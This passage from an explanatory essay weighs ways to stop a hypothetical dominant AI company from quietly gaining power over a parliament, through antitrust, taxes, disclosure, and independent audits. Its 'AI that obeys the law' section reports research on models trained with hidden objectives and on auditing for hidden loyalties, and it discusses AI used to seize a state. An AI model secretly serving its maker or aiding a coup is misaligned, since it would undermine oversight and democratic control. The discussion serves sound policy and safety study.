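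An American president has already suspended enforcement of a law that would have hurt a technology company. In April 2024 Congress passed an act that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the video app's American business or see the app banned. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the act in January 2025. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and kept extending that instruction until an investor group that included Oracle took over the American business a year later. On the four-stage test, the decision failed at the third stage for a year, even though both Congress and the Supreme Court had backed it.

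TikTok was not a dominant company, though. The app was popular, Trump wanted a deal, and Congress did little to get its own law enforced. A more determined Congress could have held hearings, withheld funding or blocked appointments. When Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, Congress will be able to demand the unpublished rules for reviewing AI models, and its committees can summon the officials who apply them.

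## How could a society detect the loss of real power and prevent it?

If Alder's parliament lost control of the company, nobody could tell from reading the statutes, because none of them would have changed. Researchers who study courts and constitutional rights face a similar problem, so they measure law and practice separately and compare the two.

### Do governments keep their constitutional promises?

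The legal scholars David Law and Mila Versteeg looked for "sham constitutions", whose guarantees governments do not honour. They read 729 constitutions from 188 countries and recorded which of 15 rights each one guaranteed. They then rated how well each country protected each right it guaranteed, from 0 to 1, and averaged the ratings. A country that guarantees ten rights, but fully protects four, half protects four and ignores two, scores 0.6.

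A government can therefore score well by promising little. Law's *Uganda at 50 and the problem of "sham constitutions"* (I-CONnect, 2012) reports that Sudan had the worst score, followed by Zimbabwe. Uganda was not among the worst 25, although a local law lecturer had just called its constitution "an elaborate farce".

Writing more promises into a constitution does not seem to help. Chilton and Versteeg (2025) found that countries that wrote many rights into their new constitutions did worse at protecting rights in practice than countries that wrote in fewer. A clause declaring parliament supreme over all companies might therefore achieve very little by itself.

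These scores also measure how governments treat citizens, which is only part of the problem. Alder's country could protect free speech and fair trials perfectly and get full marks even if its parliament could not block a merger.

### How independent are the courts?

Feld and Voigt (2003), in *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence*, built one index of how independent a country's highest court is in law and another of how independent it is in fact. The legal index has 12 parts, such as who appoints the judges and whether their terms are renewable. The factual index has eight, including how long judges actually serve, whether a government has ever removed one early or changed the number of judges, whether judges' pay has kept up with inflation, and whether other branches of government carry out the court's rulings. Each part is scored from 0 to 1. For example, an average term of 12 years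 scores 0.6, and one of 20 years or more scores 1.

Voigt, Gutmann and Feld (2014), in *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence, a Dozen Years On*, updated indices of judicial independence in law and in practice and found a correlation of −0.01 between them across 114 countries. Judges' legal protections therefore did not help predict how independent they were. Only independence in practice was associated with faster economic growth. The estimated difference between a completely dependent court and a completely independent one was 1.3 percentage points of growth a year, although part of this difference may exist because governments in thriving economies have less reason to pressure judges.

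The factual index can miss a captured court. Voigt and colleagues admit that a dictator who appointed his friends and family to the court would have no reason to remove them or cut their pay, so the court could score very well. A court whose judges always sided with Alder could score well for the same reason. The index also covers four decades of events, from 1970 to 2010, so a court's score would hardly change if it had lost its independence last year.

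Expert ratings can change faster. The Varieties of Democracy project asks thousands of experts to rate political institutions, including how far governments respect the constitution. But experts may not agree on what they are rating. For example, the project scores respect for the constitution in Algeria before its independence in 1962 and in Angola before its independence in 1975.

### An index of power over AI

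In 2025 a group of researchers proposed an *AI Power Disparity Index*, which would measure the power groups have over one another rather than their compliance with the law. It would record six things for each pair of groups. The example below applies them to Alder and the minister who could widen the merger ban, using invented figures.

| What the index would record | Alder's power over the minister |
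|---|---|
| Resources | Software that pays out pensions |
| Means of using them | A contract that is due for renewal |
| Actions affected | An order that would widen the ban |
| Change in probability | Chance of the order falls from 60% to 20% |
| Cost to Alder | Possible loss of the contract |
| Cost to the minister of refusing | Possible delays to pensions |

The designers start with four groups: universities, civil society, technology companies and governments. Experts from each group would choose the indicators over several rounds of anonymous surveys. The designers do not aim for a score of zero, since a government should have more power to make rules than a company does. The proposal describes the concepts and the procedure but contains no scores.

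The fourth row is the hardest to fill in, because somebody must estimate what the minister would have done without Alder. Experts might instead count something easier, such as press releases. The designers mention these as a possible sign of influence over the political agenda, but concede that counting them would measure it poorly. Treating technology companies as one group would also hide a single company's rise to dominance, though the designers allow for splitting the group.

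### Keeping a record of adverse decisions

A more direct approach would be to track decisions themselves. Researchers could collect proposals that would substantially harm Alder's interests from party manifestos, opinion polls, petitions and foreign laws, along with equally popular proposals that Alder does not care about. They would score each proposal on the four-stage test. The record might look like this, using invented figures.

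| | Would harm Alder | Alder is indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals collected | 40 | 40 |
| Reached the agenda | 16 | 20 |
| Adopted | 6 | 10 |
| Carried out | 3 | 8 |
| Still in force after five years | 1 | 7 |

In this example, proposals that would harm Alder do a little worse at reaching the agenda and much worse once parliament has adopted them. A reformer would conclude that the country needs stronger enforcement more than a bolder parliament. But the figures are small, and even if Alder had no influence, chance alone would produce a gap this wide in its favour about 3 per cent of the time. The last row also takes five years to fill in, so any warning from it would come late.

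Such a record could already include Colorado's first AI law, which failed at the third stage, and the law requiring TikTok to be sold or banned, which failed there for a year. Whoever keeps the record must choose which proposals to track before knowing their outcomes, or critics will suspect them of picking failures.

The record would miss proposals that politicians are too afraid to make, such as the merger bill that the committee chair quietly drops. This can make parliament look stronger than it is. Suppose politicians make equal numbers of mild and severe proposals against Alder, and 60 per cent of the mild ones and 10 per cent of the severe ones succeed. The overall success rate is 35 per cent. If fear then stops all the severe proposals, the rate rises to 60 per cent.

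Foreign laws and opinion polls help show what people might propose if they were not afraid. Researchers could also ask legislators in confidence which bills they had dropped and why, much as Crenson interviewed city leaders about air pollution. But somebody still has to decide which missing proposals count, as Polsby objected, and interviews won't reveal wishes that Alder has persuaded people not to have.

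### Competition law

Most measures proposed to prevent the loss of real power each address one mechanism of control. Competition law addresses the earliest, the growth of a dominant company. Authorities can block mergers, forbid a company from excluding its rivals, or break it up. More competition also leaves each company with less profit to protect through political influence.

American authorities measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding up the squares. If Alder and Birch have 30 per cent each and two rivals have 20 per cent each, the total is 2,600. If Alder and Birch merge, it rises to 4,400 (60² + 20² + 20²). Under guidelines from 2023, the authorities presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the total by more than 100, to above 1,800. On paper, Alder's merger would easily meet both conditions.

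Most rich countries have such laws, and the break-up of Standard Oil shows that they can defeat a very powerful company. Some governments are adding to them. California will have its own ban on monopolisation from 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), and the European Commission has adopted new guidance on how dominant companies may treat rivals.

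But courts have become reluctant to break up companies. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the market for online advertising technology. In September 2026 she declined to make Google sell its advertising exchange, and instead ordered it to work with an open industry standard and let website publishers export their data, with six years of supervision. Such orders avoid the disruption of a break-up, but they rely on the company to do technical work it would rather not do. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that the European Commission has issued 56 formal requests for one mobile platform to work with other companies' products, and that none has led to a working solution.

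Companies can also combine without merging, as Alder and Birch did with their contract to share data centres. Microsoft hired almost all the staff of the AI company Inflection, including its chief executive, and licensed its technology. The European Commission did not rule on the deal because of limits on its jurisdiction, while Britain's competition authority treated it as a merger and cleared it. The head of America's Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, has said companies should have to submit such deals for review in advance. The European Commission's draft merger guidelines of April 2026 would also allow it to examine such deals more closely.

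The main political weakness is that a president who likes a merger may let it through. In Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*, Stanley Woodward, a senior Justice Department official, calls it "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders simply to defer to unelected officials. Woodward has a point, since voters can hold a president responsible but not a career lawyer. But if political appointees can overrule career lawyers, a president friendly to Alder could use them to protect it.

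American states provide some protection because their attorneys general can sue to block a merger even if the federal government does not, as National Law Review's *DOJ Antitrust Division Defers to State Attorneys General* (2026) explains. In 2026, the Justice Department declined to object when Paramount, which already owned CBS News, bought the owner of CNN for $110 billion. Twelve states sued, then settled for promises that included an editorial board of journalists for the two news channels, according to Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026). The settlement still left one family's company in control of both channels.

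Competition can also conflict with safety. After Amodei called for developers to slow down together, AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from competition law. The Trump administration accused them of trying to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Ferguson also doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Some AI subscribers have sued four developers over an alleged agreement to slow down. An agreement to delay dangerous models might well protect the public, but it might also protect today's leading companies from newcomers. An exemption for sharing safety tests would therefore be less risky than one that let rivals agree on when to release their products.

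### Suppliers that a government can replace

Competition between AI companies does little to help a pensions agency that can use only one company's system. The agency can keep a second supplier's system ready, store its records in a format that other systems can read, and practise switching. The Pentagon's ability to replace Claude within months is the best evidence that this works.

A second supplier protects an agency much less if both suppliers depend on the same third company. Suppose each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of failing or withdrawing in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.25 per cent (0.05²). If both also rent computers from one cloud company that has a 2 per cent chance of failing, the chance of losing both rises to about 2.2 per cent, roughly nine times as high.

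Rules against dependence on suppliers exist, though mostly for business customers. Since January 2025 the European Union has required banks to plan how they would leave the suppliers of their critical computer systems. Its Data Act makes cloud companies help customers switch, and is due to ban switching charges from January 2027. In April 2025 the White House budget office told American agencies to guard against being locked in to one AI supplier, but the instruction did not cover national security systems. The main weakness is cost, because a spare system looks like waste in every year that nothing goes wrong, and a finance ministry will be tempted to cut it.

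Governments can also own some compute. Public machines let universities and agencies run open-weight models, check companies' claims and keep essential services going during a dispute. In 2025, Swiss universities even used a public supercomputer to train their own language model, Apertus, and published it for anyone to use. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with about 5,400 Nvidia chips, the same year.

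The difficulty is scale. Isambard-AI cost £225 million (roughly $300 million), about 0.03 per cent of the $895 billion that Anthropic alone has committed to spend. A country can run its pension payments on that much compute, but it cannot match the best private models, and it still has to buy the chips from Nvidia.

### Taxing AI and sharing its ownership

A tax on AI could replace some of the revenue governments would lose if wages shrank. Irwin and colleagues propose a *token tax*. Tokens are the short pieces of text that AI models read and write, and developers already charge for them. A 10 per cent tax would raise $10 on a customer's $100 bill. The cloud company that runs the model would count the tokens, so the developer could not under-report them. If outsiders could not check the count, the government would charge a standard rate based on typical use. As a last resort, auditors would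 inspect the system.

The country where people use the AI would collect the tax. Alder could not avoid it by moving its patents and profits to a subsidiary abroad, because its customers would stay where they are. Countries without AI companies of their own would also get some revenue.

The token tax is still a proposal, so there is no evidence of how well it would work. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. This would leave a large gap, because a company that replaced its accountants with an AI system would pay no token tax on it, even though such replacements reduce revenue from wage taxes. People who run models on their own machines would also be hard to tax.

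Powerful countries may also object. Canada enacted a tax on large digital companies, most of them American, but withdrew it in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it. The tax passed the first two stages of the four-stage test and failed at the third.

Wider ownership of AI companies would spread the profits directly. Norway's oil fund already holds shares on behalf of the public. The US government has begun to put $1,000 into an investment account for each child born between 2025 and 2028. People with such a stake would have an income even without work, and Alder would find it harder to pressure voters who can live without its help.

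But people can own shares in a company without controlling it, as the special share held by Anthropic's founders shows. Owners may also come to share the company's interests. If every household's income depended on Alder's profits, voters might reject the merger ban in an honest referendum. And people can lose such an income. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil money since 1982, but in 2016 its governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's highest court allowed it.

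### Limits on political money

Campaign finance rules make it harder to turn wealth into political influence. They can cap donations and spending, ban gifts from companies, or require donors to disclose their identities. Canada, for example, has banned companies and trade unions from giving to federal parties and candidates since 2007.

American law leaves much less room to limit political spending. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that the government may not limit companies' independent spending on elections, because such spending is a form of speech. Lower courts then applied the same reasoning to donations to super PACs. In 2024, about three quarters of Maine's voters approved a $5,000 cap on those donations, but a federal judge blocked it in July 2025. Supporters of *Citizens United* argue that a government could use limits on political spending to silence critics,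 which is a serious concern if those in office would write the limits.

Montana's history suggests that even a strict limit on election spending would leave a dominant company with much of its power. In 1912, nine years after Amalgamated shut down its mines, Montana's voters banned companies from spending on elections, and the ban lasted until the Supreme Court struck it down in 2012. Anaconda still dominated the state for decades through its jobs and newspapers. Spending limits are most useful where companies gain influence by spending money, as in low-profile primaries or campaigns meant to frighten legislators, but they don't address a minister's fear that pensions will go unpaid.

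### Making secrets harder to keep

Parliament can't respond to a private agreement or a powerful unreleased model that it doesn't know about. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might use AI to seize a state, recommends that developers disclose what their models can do, including those they use only internally. It also recommends disclosing who uses the models, for what and with how much compute. Where publishing these details would be dangerous, the report suggests sharing them instead with auditors, officials and legislators from all major parties.

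California requires some of this. A law in force since January 2026 makes large developers publish safety plans and summarize for the state how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. It also protects employees who report such risks. The European Union's AI Act requires documentation from developers of general-purpose models, and the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the act since August 2026.

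These laws concern safety much more than political power. California defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. An engineer who discovered that Alder's assistant gave legislators slanted advice on the merger would struggle to show that the law covered it.

History suggests that protecting whistleblowers is worthwhile. The tape that exposed Montesinos in Peru came from his own bookkeeper. But a company that had automated most of its work would employ few people with access to its secrets. Forethought therefore suggests that AI systems themselves should alert outsiders if someone asks for help with a coup. However, outsiders would soon ignore a system that raised many false alarms, and Alder's executives would have good reason to switch it off.

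### Strong AI for parliaments and courts

If only Alder and the president's staff have the best AI, legislators will depend on them to explain what a bill would do. Forethought recommends building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and sharing powerful systems with several independent bodies. With their own systems, the legislature could check whether Alder's contracts get around the ban, and courts could cope better with several hundred lawyers.

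Congress had its own advisers on new technologies, in the Office of Technology Assessment, from the early 1970s until 1995, when it stopped funding the office. In 2025 the House began giving staff access to Microsoft's Copilot, an ordinary commercial assistant. But the US government's access to unreleased models goes to the executive branch, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests models, is part of a ministry.

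The case for equal access rests mostly on principle, because nobody has tested whether better AI makes a legislature harder to overrule. Its obvious weakness is that the legislature may have to get its AI from a company it is supposed to check. If parliament checks Alder's contracts with Alder's own assistant, a second check may miss the same clause as the first. Using two developers' systems, or a public one, would reduce that risk. Better advice would also do little for a legislator who already understands the bill but is afraid to vote for it.

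### AI that obeys the law

If AI replaces the officials and soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order, one response is to build that refusal into the AI. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. It also recommends having several independent groups try to trick the systems into helping.

A system might also pass these tests while secretly serving its maker, so Forethought wants auditors to search for hidden loyalties. There is some evidence that they can find them. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of the four teams asked to find it did. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's internal workings and training data, which is a good reason to give auditors both. But the model's makers did not have a large technical lead over the auditors, as Alder might.

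Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, gain power illegitimately, but the company can change this policy. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards of this kind, and that it is often unclear how an AI should interpret an ambiguous law.

A more basic limitation is that law-abiding AI protects a parliament much better against a coup than against the quieter loss of power it faces with Alder, because everything Alder did was legal. A perfectly law-abiding AI could draft the contract that gets around the merger ban, write to every legislator and plan the data centres abroad. Forethought acknowledges that there is no sharp line between some misuse and lawful activity such as lobbying.

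### Can a society act in time?

Each of these measures is itself an adverse decision, so a parliament that has already lost control could not pass or enforce it. Irwin and colleagues therefore argue that governments should tax AI before they lose their reasons to look after citizens.

Acting early also has a political advantage. Suppose a tax would cost Alder $10 billion a year, but only if the company became dominant, and its owners think there is a 5 per cent chance of that. Their expected cost is $500 million a year. Once Alder is dominant, the same tax costs the full $10 billion, so its owners have 20 times as much reason to fight it. Parliament could therefore pass a tax now that takes effect only if, say, one company's profits exceed 2 per cent of national income.

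Acting early is risky because nobody knows whether the danger will arrive. Strict limits might slow down useful products to prevent a monopoly that competition would have prevented anyway. A tax that takes effect only when a set trigger is met avoids most of that problem, but Alder could press a later parliament to repeal it by an ordinary majority. Writing the tax into the constitution would make repeal harder, but it would also bind voters who had good reasons to change their minds.

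Reform can still succeed after a gap has opened, so the objection is also too strong if it means that any gap makes reform hopeless. Chile introduced its secret ballot while landlords still controlled many rural votes. A parliament that has lost its power over competition law may still control elections or court procedure, and can use those powers to win back the power it lost.

### Would the power just move to the government?

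80,000 Hours warns that stronger oversight of AI companies can make it harder for the companies to take control but easier for officials. The worry is greatest for proposals to bring all advanced AI development into a single national project. Forethought accepts that such a project could reduce dangerous competition and protect models from theft. But the army and the rest of the government would depend on one supplier, and no rival developer would have the skill to check its systems for hidden loyalties. Forethought would avoid centralisation unless other dangers made it necessary. If it did happen, legislative committees and courts should oversee the project, and several companies should be able to sell access to its models.

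Some measures add much more to the executive's power than others. An official who can secretly approve or forbid models can use that power against any developer. Publishing what models can do gives that official hardly any new power, and also informs legislators, journalists and rival companies. Competition law falls between these, because a president can drop a federal case or threaten a critic with one, but cannot stop California from suing under its own law. Giving more people the power to sue makes it harder for Alder to escape by winning over one official, but it also leads to more lawsuits, some of them bad.

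*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) applies the same constitutional idea of divided power more widely, with checks among citizens, the state, companies and AI systems themselves. But counting AI systems as a separate party is risky, because if Alder trains the system that is supposed to check Alder, that system is not a separate party.

Somebody powerful has to agree to these safeguards. Forethought argues that even the most powerful leaders have reason to agree, as long as none of them knows who would end up with the most power. Alder's founders might fear a president who controls all AI, and the president might fear Alder. Both could then accept independent auditors and a well-equipped parliament as protection against the other. Either would have much less reason to accept them after becoming clearly more powerful than the other.
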